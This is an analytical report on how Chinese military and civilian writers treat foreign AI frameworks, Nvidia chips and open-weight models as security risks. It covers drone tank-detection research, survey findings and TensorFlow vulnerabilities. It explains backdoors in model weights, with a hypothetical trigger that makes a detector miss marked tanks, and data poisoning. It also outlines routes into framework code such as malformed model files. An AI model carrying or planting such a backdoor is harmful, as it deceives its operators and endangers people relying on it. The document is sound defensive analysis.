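# Foreign AI frameworks, chips and open models as security risks in Chinese military writing

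## The foreign parts of a Chinese military AI system

The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, builds its artificial intelligence partly from foreign parts. Its engineers write neural networks in PyTorch, an American AI framework (a software library for writing, training and running such networks). They train the networks on chips from Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market for AI processors. Some start from an open-weight model, a trained model whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Writers in the PLA, the Chinese defence industry and civilian state bodies have warned that such parts could hide a backdoor, carry corrupted data or become unavailable in a crisis, and many want Chinese replacements.

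A drone that recognises military vehicles illustrates where the foreign parts are used. Its camera films the ground, and an onboard neural network draws a box around each tank and labels it for an operator or a weapon. Chinese firms already advertise such equipment. One example in the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *China's Civil-Military Drone Fusion* (2026) is Xuzhou Shuotai Technology, which claims that its V-4100 vision module has "autonomous target recognition" and fits on a 10-inch quadrotor. This is only the manufacturer's claim, but published research also describes Chinese work on this kind of recognition. Li, Mao and Yu (2024), one of whom works at the Northern Vehicle Research Institute in Beijing, adapted a public detection model to recognise armoured vehicles from the air. Wu, Lian and colleagues (2026), at the PLA Army Academy of Artillery and Air Defense in Hefei, trained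 several detectors to find tanks in drone images. Their paper, *ST1.0*, gives something close to a list of the parts they used.

### From training images to the drone

A detector learns to find tanks from thousands of pictures in which people have marked them. Armies have few such pictures because they can't photograph a battle before it happens. Wu and colleagues therefore assembled 4,800 artificial images: 1,600 from their laboratory's own simulator, 1,600 from the Czech combat game Arma 3, and 1,600 scraped largely from the internet, mostly showing other games such as War Thunder and World of Tanks. They tested the detector on 1,000 pictures from the war in Ukraine and 41 drone-view photographs from two American image collections, ImageNet and Open Images.

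The academy's own simulated data gave the worst results. On the Ukrainian pictures, detectors trained only on that data scored between 2 and 7 percent in average precision, a measure of how accurately the boxes and labels match the real targets. Detectors trained only on the scraped images scored between 20 and 37 percent. Wu and colleagues attribute the gap to the simulator's less realistic look and its crowds of tiny tanks, so the data's nationality as such doesn't explain it. Still, the academy had a domestic substitute for this layer, and the foreign material worked better. Training on all three sets together gave the best result, 42.3 percent.

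The next part is the pretrained weights. Engineers seldom train a detector from scratch; they adjust a network already trained on everyday photographs. The Hefei team loaded one of its detectors, YOLOv10, with weights pretrained on COCO, a photograph collection that Microsoft researchers helped to create. This part is hard to assign to one country. Researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing made YOLOv10, but they built it on code from the American company Ultralytics. RT-DETR, the detector that did best on the Ukrainian pictures, came largely from the Chinese company Baidu. The YOLO family began with Joseph Redmon, a graduate student in Seattle. Barker (2021) notes in *Giving Precision Munitions 'Eyes' and a 'Brain'* that the US Office of Naval Research paid for part of that work.

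The framework turns all this into a running program. It supplies ready-made building blocks and calculates how every parameter should change after each mistake in training. Wu and colleagues used PyTorch, which began at Facebook. PyTorch needs other software to translate its operations into instructions for a particular chip. For Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many calculations in parallel, that software is Nvidia's CUDA.

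The training chip in Hefei was a modest Nvidia RTX 3080, apparently in a laptop, judging by the parts. Other military users want far more powerful chips. In an October 2025 article carried by TechCentral, Reuters counted 35 patent applications over two years that mentioned Nvidia's A100 data-centre chip. The applicants were the PLA's National University of Defense Technology and seven universities with a history of defence research. The same institutions filed 15 applications that mentioned Ascend, Huawei's rival chip. Patents do not prove that anyone built the product, and Reuters could not tell whether the chips had reached China before Washington banned their export in 2022. Tenders also provide some evidence of demand. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, by McFaul and Bresnick of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in Washington,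 describes a PLA laboratory's request for sixteen Nvidia H100s in May 2025. The two analysts also found many tenders that require domestic technology, and they say they cannot estimate how widely the PLA uses American chips.

Limits on size and power leave a drone's onboard chips with orders of magnitude less computing speed than data-centre processors, as CSET's *Onboard AI Constraints and Limitations* explains. Engineers therefore pass the finished model through a compiler, which rearranges its operations to suit the small chip and often stores its numbers less precisely. Wu and colleagues stop before this step, but civilian research shows a common way to do it. *Decoupling Ego-Motion from Target Dynamics via Dual-Interval Motion Cues for UAV Detection* (2026) describes a model trained in PyTorch on an Nvidia card, then run through Nvidia's TensorRT compiler on a Jetson, Nvidia's small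 computer for machines such as drones. Drawing 11.4 watts on the smallest current Jetson, the detector in *LAF-YOLOv10 with Partial Convolution Backbone, Attention-Guided Feature Pyramid, Auxiliary P2 Head* (2026) processed 24.3 frames a second, not far above the usual minimum of 20 for slow flight.

Chinese weapons researchers have also used Jetsons. Shephard Media's *China turns to US-made AI chips to boost hypersonic weapon performance* covers a 2024 project in which a university in Dalian and a Beijing engine institute used one to improve a scramjet, an air-breathing engine used in some hypersonic weapons.

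The last layer is the websites from which engineers download code, weights and images. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, and Hugging Face are the best known. China has its own, including GitCode, which hosts *AMAD-5*, a set of drone-view images with labels for tanks, other military vehicles, soldiers, civilians and civilian cars. Using a Chinese host changes where someone could block or alter the download, but the files themselves may still be foreign.

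| Layer | Typical foreign supplier | Chinese substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | ImageNet, Open Images, COCO, commercial games | PLA simulators, exercise and reconnaissance imagery |
| Pretrained weights | Ultralytics' YOLO models, Meta's Llama for language | Baidu's RT-DETR; DeepSeek and Qwen for language |
| Framework | PyTorch (Meta), TensorFlow (Google) | PaddlePaddle (Baidu), MindSpore (Huawei) |
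| Compiler and chip software | TensorRT and CUDA (Nvidia) | CANN (Huawei) |
| Training chip | Nvidia A100, H100 and consumer cards | Huawei Ascend |
| Onboard chip | Nvidia Jetson | Smaller Ascend chips, Rockchip processors |
| Distribution | GitHub, Hugging Face | GitCode, Gitee, ModelScope |

So every layer has a Chinese substitute of some kind, though the Hefei simulator shows that a substitute can perform badly. Engineers do not always treat the foreign parts as a problem. Wu and colleagues list PyTorch and Nvidia in their set-up without comment. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) work at the Academy of Military Sciences (AMS), the PLA's leading research institution. Their paper, *A Review of UAV Vision Technologies for Intelligent Combat Scenarios*, lists five obstacles to drone vision in combat, including scarce battlefield data and weak onboard computers, but none concerns where components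 come from.

### Backdoors, poisoning and cutoff

A **backdoor** (后门) is a hidden function that someone deliberately puts in code, a chip or a model's weights for later use. In a model, a trigger usually activates it, which is a particular pattern in the input. Suppose whoever supplied the drone's weights had trained them so that the detector missed any tank with a certain checked panel on its turret. The detector would pass every ordinary test and fail only when the panel appeared.

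**Data poisoning** (数据投毒) means corrupting the training data so that the model misbehaves, either generally or only in response to a trigger. It is one way to put a backdoor into a model. Barker, then a research intern at the US National Defense University, wrote that knowing which algorithms the PLA uses would let the United States "exploit opportunities for data poisoning". This was a personal suggestion, not evidence of an American programme, but a Chinese officer worried about poisoning can cite it as a published American recommendation.

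The Hefei academy's data shows how the opening could arise. Wu and colleagues complain of "data pollution" in scraped images, meaning duplicates and poor quality. They removed copies by comparing file names and digital fingerprints, had people with military knowledge draw the boxes, and checked samples afterwards. These checks should catch a truck labelled as a tank, but Wu and colleagues describe no test for deliberate tampering, such as a faint mark an attacker has added to correctly labelled pictures.

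A **cutoff** (断供) is the loss of a foreign product, service, licence or update caused by a government's or supplier's decision. It requires no hidden function, and the victim notices it at once. The damage depends on which layer is affected. A copy of PyTorch on an academy's own disk keeps working after the academy loses access to GitHub, but a broken GPU has to be replaced, which a cutoff can prevent.

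Chinese texts also often blur the distinction between a backdoor and a **vulnerability** (漏洞), a flaw that an attacker can exploit but that programmers usually leave by accident. For example, the civilian document *人工智能安全框架（2020 年）* ("AI Security Framework") attributes the risk of backdoors and code flaws in open-source frameworks and model libraries to both sabotage by developers and imperfect coding, in a single sentence. It then cites a September 2020 disclosure in which the Chinese security company 360 reported 24 vulnerabilities in TensorFlow, which is evidence of imperfect coding but not of sabotage.

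Programmers can patch an accidental flaw, and a Chinese framework will have such flaws too, so a count of vulnerabilities is a weak reason for China to replace TensorFlow. A planted backdoor would be a much stronger reason, because it would show that the supplier can't be trusted. A claim that a flaw was planted needs evidence of intent, even though the two can be hard to tell apart from outside. A careful saboteur would make a backdoor look like a mistake, and an intelligence agency can exploit a genuine mistake that it finds before anyone else.

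### The vocabulary of dependence

Two expressions recur in Chinese writing on this subject. 自主可控 (*zizhu kekong*), "self-reliant and controllable", is the policy standard for technology that China can make, inspect and maintain without foreign permission. 卡脖子 (*ka bozi*), roughly "to grip by the neck", describes a chokepoint, a technology that China depends on foreign suppliers to provide and that they could withhold.

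The first expression makes two demands, and a technology can meet one without meeting the other. Anyone can read PyTorch's source code, which makes it fairly controllable even though foreigners lead its development. Nvidia's chips are closed designs from a foreign company, so they meet neither demand. A Chinese framework that contained large pieces of unexamined foreign code would be Chinese in name but not much easier to trust than a foreign one. Companies also use the label for marketing. According to the Reuters article, the contractor Shanxi 100 Trust Information Technology advertises its reliance on domestic components such as Huawei's Ascend chips, so a firm that repeats the official language may be expressing a security concern, looking for a contract, or both.

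### The shocks of 2013 to 2019

Chinese officials worried about foreign computers long before deep learning, but three events shaped their present concerns. The first came in June 2013, when Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, gave journalists documents about the agency's surveillance, including its access to data from American internet companies. He also told a Hong Kong newspaper that the agency had hacked targets in mainland China. After that, it seemed plausible that an American product might serve American intelligence.

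The second shock was about supply. In April 2018 the US Commerce Department barred American companies from selling parts and software to ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment, because it had broken the terms of a sanctions settlement. ZTE halted its main operations within weeks, and resumed them only after Washington lifted the order that summer. In May 2019 the department put Huawei on its Entity List, which requires American firms to obtain a licence before they export to the companies on it. (DigiChina's *Can China Grow Its Own AI Tech Base?* (2019) describes the ZTE measure as an Entity List addition too; it was in fact a denial order, a flat ban.)

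Tan Tieniu of the Chinese Academy of Sciences warned China's legislature in autumn 2018 that the country's AI industry could face a crisis like ZTE's if it did not build its own foundations, according to DigiChina. A popular technology account on WeChat called American open-source frameworks "traps". Hu and Soo reported in *China's reliance on US-origin platforms for deep learning raises questions* that some in the industry wanted a strong Chinese framework as protection against a "doomsday scenario". They also met an engineer at a Shanghai start-up that had simply chosen TensorFlow and PyTorch.

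China did depend on foreign frameworks and chips at the time. By DigiChina's count, PaddlePaddle trailed the two American frameworks by a factor of 3 to 10 on various measures of GitHub activity. Chinese AI chips could mostly run finished models rather than train new ones. The investor Kai-Fu Lee didn't think the dependence mattered. He argued that the great discoveries in AI were over and that the advantage now lay in applying them, which Chinese companies could do well with American tools.

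These assessments date from 2018 and 2019 and no longer describe China accurately. Huawei announced MindSpore and its first training chip in August 2019. In April 2026, McFaul and Bresnick wrote that Zhipu, a Chinese AI company, was reportedly training language models on Huawei chips, and that PLA units were seeking models from DeepSeek and Alibaba. They added that many of those models were trained on American-designed chips. Some of the dependence on foreign technology has moved to an earlier stage of the supply chain, where PLA buyers no longer see it.

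### Who counts as a military author

Chinese military writing includes PLA newspapers (above all the *PLA Daily*), the journals and papers of PLA universities, the work of AMS, and papers from defence-industry research institutes. An author's employer is a better guide than the journal to whether a paper counts as military writing. Wu and colleagues, for example, published in a civilian imaging journal but teach and study at a PLA academy.

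Defence-industry authors need separate treatment because they often have something to sell. For example, Yang, Fu and Xu (2020), of the Jiangsu Automation Research Institute, discuss the difficulties of military AI in *Research on key technologies of basic hardware and software architecture* and present the training platform and onboard computing platform they designed in response. Their account of the difficulties may be right, but it also supports the case for their platforms.

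In *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, Bresnick (2024) examined 59 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 that discuss obstacles to military AI. PLA affiliates wrote 20 of them, defence-industry researchers 16 and academics at civilian universities 12; the other 11 had no stated affiliation or came from other companies and a ministry. Bresnick cautions that even a PLA author may not know the latest programmes or have permission to discuss them, and that open criticism of the PLA can damage a career. He therefore reads a recommendation ("China should develop X") as a sign that the author sees a weakness. That seems sensible, though it risks treating a routine call for more funding as an admission of weakness.

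Tenders are a useful check on the opinions in Chinese military writing because they show which chips units asked for. *China's Military AI Wish List*, by Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, examines thousands of tenders from 2023 and 2024. Tenders don't show whether the units received what they requested.

This section also uses sources from civilian state bodies because they write about frameworks and software risk at length. For example, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, covers PaddlePaddle and MindSpore in detail in its *White Paper on AI Framework Development (2022)*. The PLA also relies on civilian technology, as *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) describes, so what civilian engineers use today may well reach a military unit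 later.

But CAICT does not speak for the PLA, which answers to the Communist Party's Central Military Commission. The ministry belongs to the civilian government and its job is to promote Chinese industry, although the agency that supervises the defence industry also sits under it. A CAICT warning about TensorFlow is therefore evidence of what a civilian industrial body thinks, and we need texts written by officers to tell whether they share that view.

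## What Chinese military authors say about foreign AI technology

Chinese military authors write a lot about the dangers of AI but little about the dangers of foreign AI. Neither Bresnick's survey of their articles nor the individual texts considered here include a warning by a military author that names PyTorch or TensorFlow. Only one of those texts mentions TensorFlow, and it describes the framework as a useful tool. Military authors warn about poisoned data, tampering with algorithms, models that the PLA cannot control and a shortage of Chinese-made chips. But they usually blame an unnamed adversary who breaks in from outside, and seldom a foreign supplier.

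These judgements are firm for the handful of texts examined here but only tentative for Chinese military writing in general, because so few texts can't show what the *PLA Daily* and the defence-industry journals print over several years.

### A survey of 130 articles

Bresnick provides the broadest survey. He used search results from CNKI, the main Chinese database of academic journals, as of 30 March 2023. The search covered articles from 2020 to 2022 whose title or abstract paired AI or machine learning with deterrence, nuclear weapons or strategic stability, or paired AI with weapons. He discarded the irrelevant articles and read the remaining 130 in full. He recorded each concern and recommendation in the 59 that discuss obstacles to military AI. *National Defense Technology* (国防科技) published nine of the 59, more than any other journal, and the National University of Defense Technology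 was the most common affiliation.

Bresnick sorts the obstacles under seven headings: the trustworthiness of AI systems, data, network and cyber security, sensors, communications, standards, and testing. He mentions dependence on foreign technology only in passing, under data and sensors, and never mentions PyTorch or TensorFlow.

That absence is informative but not conclusive. Bresnick summarises 59 articles in a short report, so he may have left out a brief complaint about an American framework. His keyword search could also have missed relevant articles, because one about securing the deep-learning software in a command system would enter the sample only if its title or abstract also mentioned weapons or deterrence. Searching the same journals for 框架 (framework) or 开源 (open source) would test the question more directly.

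### An adversary who breaks in

Several authors in the survey fear that an enemy will corrupt training data. Chen Xi, Ge Tengfei and Song Daoqing warned in the *Journal of Intelligence* in June 2021 that adversaries could contaminate the data, causing a system to make errors or become unusable. In a March 2020 article on nuclear weapons in the *Aerodynamic Missile Journal*, Wu Xiaolong and two co-authors are among those who say that the more data a military holds, the harder it is to protect, and the more chances an adversary has to alter the data and the algorithms.

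In *Foreign Affairs Review* in May 2022, Zhang Huang and Du Yanyun, both affiliated with the PLA, discussed a 2011 cyberattack on Predator and Reaper drones at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada. They took it as a sign that even the most advanced militaries remain vulnerable, and they listed algorithm tampering among the threats that are hard to prevent.

In Bresnick's summaries of these articles, the attacker gets in through a network or reaches data that the military already holds. The remedies in the survey address those threats. Some authors recommend "zero trust", in which a network keeps checking its users and devices instead of trusting those already inside. Others want networks that keep working after an intrusion, automatic detection of vulnerabilities, or blockchain records that would expose altered data. Most of these measures would do little about a backdoor that was already in a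 model's weights when a PLA laboratory downloaded them. Blockchain records, for example, would expose only changes made after the weights were recorded.

Civilian academics who write about military AI can also overlook where the software comes from. *Application progress of artificial intelligence in military confrontation*, by Zhang, Shi and colleagues, most of them at the University of Science and Technology Beijing, lists five defects of AI in combat. One is that AI is essentially a software program, which may contain design errors or come under enemy attack, but the paper does not discuss who wrote the program.

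The military authors' complaints about training data are mostly that China has too little of its own. The PLA has not fought a war in over four decades, and its exercises lack the intensity of real combat. Two authors at the Dalian Naval Academy note that some military data still exists only on paper. They also recommend partnerships with commercial data-processing firms, which would cut costs and improve the data but would also give more outsiders access to it. Bresnick reports no complaint that the PLA relies on foreign image collections such as ImageNet.

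One military text, *Overview of Backdoor Attacks and Detection in Intelligent Software* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2024), deals directly with backdoors. It reviews how attackers hide malicious functions in software and how defenders can find them, with particular attention to deep neural networks. All five authors work at the PLA's Army Engineering University in Nanjing. The abstract describes an attacker who uses the hidden function to steal data or carry out other malicious operations, but it names no country, company or framework. Any software engineering department might have written a similar review, so it shows that PLA researchers study backdoors but not that they suspect American suppliers of using them.

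The same knowledge also has offensive uses. *Artificial intelligence technology, a powerful weapon for strengthening the military* (Sun 2026) urges China to develop technology and weapons for defeating an enemy's AI, so an officer who reads about backdoors may be thinking about American systems as well as Chinese ones. Sun Bailin, born in 1936, is a major general and AMS researcher who has served as deputy head of the academy's research guidance department.

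### Chips and sensors that China might not get

Military and defence-industry authors are more explicit about foreign dependence when they write about hardware. Bresnick writes that "a few papers" stress the importance of making semiconductors in China. He cites Xu Wenjia's January 2020 article on AI in helicopters and a May 2021 review of unmanned anti-aircraft weapons by Yang Wei and colleagues in the *Journal of Gun Launch & Control*. As Bresnick presents them, the authors care about chips because processing large amounts of data takes powerful computers. He mentions no fear of hidden functions in foreign chips.

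The most complete warning in the survey is about sensors. Guo Yuansheng, vice chairman of the China Sensors and IoT Industry Alliance, wrote in January 2020 that the industry feared competition between the United States and China would make it "impossible" to obtain the most advanced technologies and processes from developed countries. He wanted an industrial policy to fund companies working on semiconductors, ceramics, polymers and optical fibres for sensors.

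Unlike most authors, Guo names the part, explains how China might lose access to it and proposes a remedy. But he speaks for the industry that the remedy would fund. He also complains that foreign manufacturers have produced good sensors for so long that Chinese companies struggle to enter the market, a commercial grievance that would exist even without US restrictions.

Yet authors with a commercial interest do not always warn against foreign technology. In March 2020, ten months after the United States put Huawei on its Entity List, Yang and colleagues at the Jiangsu Automation Research Institute were promoting their own training and onboard computing platforms. In their abstract and introduction, they write that military AI is still immature and needs strong computing power, and that they designed the platforms with reference to the industry's mainstream hardware and software. That mainstream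 was largely American in 2020, and neither the abstract nor the introduction presents the platforms as protection against American pressure.

### Large models that the PLA cannot control

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, military authors gained a prominent foreign product to discuss. Haver (2025) collected their writing on generative AI in intelligence work in *Artificial Eyes*, a report for the American threat-intelligence company Recorded Future. She found four relevant articles in the *PLA Daily*. Two from the spring of 2023 treat ChatGPT as a promising aid. In one, Mao Weihao suggests that ChatGPT could search the internet for valuable intelligence in peacetime and merge battlefield reports in wartime.

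In one of the other two, Liu Kui and Wang Bingbing warned in August 2024 that a large model has only the information in its training data, so it cannot replace up-to-date intelligence. The other, from June 2020, warned that foreign intelligence agencies could use deepfakes to mislead their rivals. In Haver's summaries, nobody objects to ChatGPT because it is American. But she was looking for articles about intelligence work, so she would have left out a *PLA Daily* article about software supply.

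In November 2023, Tang Shanhong and colleagues at the AMS's Military Science Information Research Center described several problems with using generative AI for intelligence on defence science and technology. They worried that competitors would use it to forge technical documents. They also noted that nobody had built a model specifically for this work, that state secrets are difficult to use as training material, and that models can leak data. Without a specialised model, the work depends on general-purpose products, but their complaint is about how well those products suit the job. AMS researchers also helped build a military intelligence model on Meta's Llama in 2024, and Haver reports that their objection to existing models was hallucination.

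In *Review of Military Applications of Foundation Model Technology* (2024), Gao, Shen and colleagues make the strongest demand for control. They work at the Engineering University of the People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force that is separate from the PLA but also answers to the Central Military Commission. They warn against casually integrating large models that nobody can guarantee are "safe and controllable" (安全可控), because such models could leak secrets or mislead commanders.

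They recommend that the military choose models it can run offline, on networks physically separated from the internet. They also say it should be able to trace where a model's training texts came from, and should regularly check the model's answers for unsafe content and for bias in how it handles military language. They accept that isolation can make a model perform worse, and suggest sorting military tasks into finer categories to balance isolation and performance.

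An offline model can't send secrets to its maker, and its maker can't switch it off. But a backdoor in the weights can still work, because its trigger can arrive in an ordinary document or photograph. Regular checks of the model's answers would probably miss the backdoor.

"Safe and controllable" resembles the official standard 自主可控 but leaves out 自主 (self-reliant). Chinese regulators have sometimes used "safe and controllable" to favour domestic suppliers, but Gao and colleagues don't appear to use it that way. They say that the choice of a base model depends on its performance, size, cost, openness, security, reliability and range of uses, and they do not mention nationality. Their comparison of military AI platforms includes Tianji, a product of the Chinese company Yuanting Technology. Its built-in models include Llama and BLOOM, a model from the international BigScience project, and Gao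 and colleagues list this among its technical advantages.

### Frameworks and other military software

*Exploration of the Development Trend of Software Support in Intelligent Weapon Systems* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is the best place to look for a complaint about frameworks. It discusses how the PLA should maintain and update the software in its equipment. It appeared in the *Journal of Information Engineering University*, which belongs to a PLA university. Publishing there doesn't prove that the authors are officers, but they call the PLA "our military".

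Chen and colleagues use the official terms for dependence on foreign technology. They write that Huawei's HarmonyOS operating system has achieved self-reliance and control across all its layers for the first time. They credit the Chinese database Dameng, which runs thousands of systems in finance and the defence industry, with removing a chokepoint risk. Their account of progress omits AI frameworks. It does not mention MindSpore or PaddlePaddle, or describe PyTorch or TensorFlow as a remaining weakness.

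TensorFlow appears a page or two later, in a passage on how to update software quickly on the battlefield. Chen and colleagues describe TensorFlow Lite, Google's version of the framework for phones and other small devices. They say that sending only the changed parts of a model cuts the data needed for an update by 83 percent, but cite no source. They also credit Red Hat, an American software company, with a way to shrink software packages to less than 500 megabytes. Perhaps they want to illustrate the techniques and expect the PLA to build its own versions. Still, if they regarded Google's framework as a security risk, they would probably have said so here.

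They also attribute most software faults to logical errors that people make during development and to changes in how the military uses the software and what it needs, and they do not list sabotage as a cause.

The closest thing to a warning about named frameworks comes from a student at the Beijing Institute of Technology, a civilian university with long ties to the defence industry. In *面向深度学习软件库的动态漏洞挖掘方法* ("Dynamic vulnerability discovery for deep-learning software libraries"), Liu (2022) listed TensorFlow and PyTorch among the main frameworks and said that AI frameworks lack strict security testing. Liu was referring to coding errors, not sabotage. Other civilian sources are more direct than the military ones. *人工智能安全框架（2020 年）* raises the possibility of deliberate sabotage, CAICT discusses both American frameworks, and Hu and Soo found people in the industry who feared losing access to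 them.

### How specific the warnings are

The table shows who wrote each main text, what they worried about and what they proposed. The entries for Guo, Xu, Yang Wei, Chen Xi and Zhang Huang rely on Bresnick's summaries, and the entry for Tang relies on Haver's.

| Author and institution | Journal and date | Part at issue | Harm feared | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo Yuansheng, China Sensors and IoT Industry Alliance | *Chinese High Technology*, January 2020 | Sensors | Loss of foreign technology | State support for Chinese producers |
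| Xu Wenjia | *Electronic Technology & Software Engineering*, January 2020 | Chips | Too little computing power | Chinese semiconductors |
| Yang and colleagues, Jiangsu Automation Research Institute | *Information Technology and Network Security*, March 2020 | Hardware and software platforms | Immature AI, too little computing power | The institute's own platforms |
| Yang Wei and colleagues | *Journal of Gun Launch & Control*, May 2021 | Chips | Too little computing power | Chinese semiconductors |
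| Chen Xi and colleagues | *Journal of Intelligence*, June 2021 | Training data | Errors, unusable systems | None reported |
| Zhang Huang and Du Yanyun, PLA-affiliated | *Foreign Affairs Review*, May 2022 | Networks, data and algorithms | Paralysis, tampering, destroyed data | None reported |
| Tang Shanhong and colleagues, AMS | *Information Studies: Theory & Application*, November 2023 | Generative models and their training texts | Forged documents, leaks, unreliable answers | Recommendations for using generative AI while mitigating these problems |
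| Xiao and colleagues, PLA Army Engineering University | *Software Guide* (软件导刊), June 2024 | Software and neural networks | Backdoors that steal data or do other damage | Detection and defence methods |
| Gao and colleagues, Engineering University of the People's Armed Police | *Journal of Nanjing University of Aeronautics & Astronautics*, October 2024 | Large models | Leaked secrets, misled commanders | Offline models on isolated networks |
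| Chen and colleagues | *Journal of Information Engineering University*, 2025 | Operating systems and databases | Chokepoints | HarmonyOS, Dameng |
| Sun, AMS | *Techniques of Automation and Applications*, February 2026 | AI systems in general | Hacking, leaks | Stronger protection |

Guo clearly sees foreign origin as part of the problem, as do Chen and colleagues. Xu and Yang Wei presumably do too, since they want chips made in China. All of them are concerned with what China can obtain or make for itself. Other texts mention data poisoning and backdoors but do not connect them with a foreign supplier. So this literature contains fears of both a cutoff and a backdoor, but no text in the table suggests that an American company might plant a backdoor in something the PLA uses.

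Much of the language about self-reliance is very general. Sun, for example, opens a short passage on logistics with a call for more "independent research and development" (自主研发), then mainly discusses common standards and interfaces. He doesn't say which technologies China should develop independently or why the existing ones are unsafe.

When the military authors do name products, they present foreign ones as tools or examples and Chinese ones as achievements. Chen and colleagues treat TensorFlow Lite and HarmonyOS this way. None of the military authors attributes a specific flaw to a named foreign AI product.

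Tests are even rarer. Neither Gao and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues report that anyone has inspected the code of a foreign framework, scanned a downloaded model for triggers or taken a chip apart. Xiao and colleagues provide useful groundwork by surveying detection methods, but their survey does not include findings about any particular product. On this evidence, warnings about foreign AI technology are uncommon in military texts, and most are too general for an engineer to act on.

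### After the chip controls and DeepSeek

On 7 October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. Bresnick's survey can't show whether warnings increased afterwards, because it ends in December 2022 and, as he notes, the vast majority of the articles appeared before then. It does show that worries about hardware supply predate the controls. Xu, Yang Wei and Guo all wrote in 2020 or 2021, after the measures against ZTE and Huawei.

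The later texts contain surprisingly little about the controls. Gao and colleagues, writing about eighteen months after Washington announced them, say that training a large model requires powerful hardware, but the three main obstacles they discuss are a shortage of good military texts, the lack of a common way to evaluate models, and security. They never mention Nvidia or export restrictions. Chen and colleagues complain in 2025 that some equipment still has old embedded computers and that the computer on a single drone can do little more than collect simple flight data, but they do not blame American policy for either problem. Procurement tenders may be better evidence of the controls' effect, since McFaul and Bresnick found many that require domestic technology.

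The rise of the Chinese company DeepSeek in early 2025 changed what the PLA could choose from. Haver judges that Chinese military developers had very likely built intelligence tools on a mixture of foreign and domestic models, including some from Meta, OpenAI and BigScience. She also judges that the PLA very likely adopted DeepSeek's models rapidly in early 2025, and she cites a defence contractor that claims to have supplied it with a DeepSeek-based system for analysing open sources. (She warns that companies selling such tools have reason to exaggerate.)

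DeepSeek's models were capable, cheap to run and good at Chinese, so a unit with no security concerns might also have chosen them. Their adoption is therefore weak evidence of a move away from foreign models for security reasons. A statement from an officer giving foreign origin as the reason for switching would be stronger evidence, but the texts considered here contain no such statement.

Dependence on foreign technology does not seem to have become a major theme afterwards either. Sun's survey of military AI, submitted in September 2025, does not discuss foreign frameworks, chips or models as a weakness. He illustrates large models with OpenAI's products and doesn't mention DeepSeek. His bibliography includes 13 *PLA Daily* articles from January to August 2025, and only one title mentions a danger, which is hallucination. Titles are weak evidence, and Sun chose the articles for his own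 purposes, but they give some idea of what the newspaper was printing about AI at the time.

The defence ministry's public statements have had a different focus. In March 2026 a journalist asked its spokesman, Jiang Bin, about the American military's use of AI in operations against Venezuela and Iran. According to Tencent News' *人工智能军事应用应坚持由人主导、防止失控* ("Military uses of AI should keep humans in charge and prevent loss of control"), he warned against letting algorithms decide who lives and dies. Because the question was about American conduct, he had little reason to discuss the PLA's own software.

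### What secrecy and censorship hide

Published articles are an imperfect record of what PLA officers believe. Bresnick points out that authors may censor themselves as Chinese politics becomes more restrictive, and that the state may remove whole publications. Secrecy rules also affect what authors write about. Gao and colleagues say they took these rules into account when choosing the two missions to describe in their review, one of which was earthquake relief.

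Secrecy probably hides specific warnings more than general ones. An officer who wrote that a particular missile unit relied on an old version of TensorFlow would reveal a possible target to the United States. Publishing an internal test that found a flaw, or a list of foreign products that units must remove, would do the same. If such documents exist, they would not appear in an open journal, so the lack of specific warnings is poor evidence that the PLA has no specific concerns.

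The lack of general warnings is harder to explain this way. Self-reliance in technology is official policy, so an author who wrote that China should stop depending on American frameworks would be repeating the party's line and revealing nothing. Civilian bodies publish such warnings, so censors allow the subject. If many military authors were worried, at least some would probably say so in general terms, as Chen and colleagues do for operating systems and databases.

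The silence about frameworks may have more ordinary explanations. Officers who write about command and strategy tend to discuss "algorithms" and "data", and many may never have had to choose a software library. Engineers who do choose one can download PyTorch for free, read its source code and keep a copy, so it may feel less foreign to them than an Nvidia chip does.

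## Vulnerabilities and backdoors in framework code

Besides calculating neural networks, PyTorch opens model files and pulls in packages that other people wrote. A compiler later turns the trained model into a program for a particular chip. An attacker can get in through an accidental flaw, a malicious package, a model file that runs code, or altered training or compiler code. Attackers or researchers have demonstrated each of these methods, and all of them can work even if the developers at Google and Meta are honest.

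### Accidental flaws and 360's discoveries

Frameworks do their heavy calculation in C++, a fast language that leaves programmers to manage memory themselves. When such code opens a model file, it must check the numbers in the file before using them as positions in memory. If it skips a check, whoever wrote the file can make it read or overwrite memory that it should not touch. This usually causes a crash, but a skilled attacker can sometimes overwrite memory so that the computer runs the attacker's instructions.

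GCVE's database entry *CVE-2020-15211* (2020) describes a flaw of this kind in TensorFlow Lite, the version of TensorFlow for small devices. A model file numbers its tensors, the arrays that pass between the network's operations, and each operation lists the tensors it needs by number. Some are optional, and the file marks a missing one with -1. Code that treats -1 as an ordinary position accesses memory outside the array of tensors. This matters for battlefield updates like those that Chen and colleagues discuss, because the onboard software has to open a new file for every updated model.

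Other TensorFlow flaws from September 2020 vary widely in seriousness. IBM's *Numerous CVE entires for TensorFlow in Watson Machine Learning Community Edition* describes one that causes a crash and corrupts data when someone renames required entries in a saved model. IBM scored it 9 out of 10 but rated the attack as difficult. Cybersecurity Help's *Multiple vulnerabilities in TensorFlow* (2020) includes a flaw that lets one very large number in a model exhaust the computer's memory. GCVE's *CVE-2020-15193* (2020) describes a flaw that arises when a program passes the wrong type of object to a conversion function. An outsider would find this flaw much harder to exploit, because someone's program has to make the faulty call.

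The Chinese security company 360 disclosed 24 TensorFlow flaws that it had found by fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of malformed inputs to see which ones break it. According to *人工智能安全框架（2020 年）*, 360 built one fuzzing tool for frameworks on servers and another for frameworks on devices. By 20 November 2020, CVE, the main public catalogue of vulnerabilities, listed 37 for TensorFlow, so 360 alone had found about two thirds of them. It had also found more than 100 flaws in the components that frameworks depend on. The figure of 24 is credible because Cybersecurity Help's bulletin of 24 September lists 25 TensorFlow flaws, though the two lists may not match exactly.

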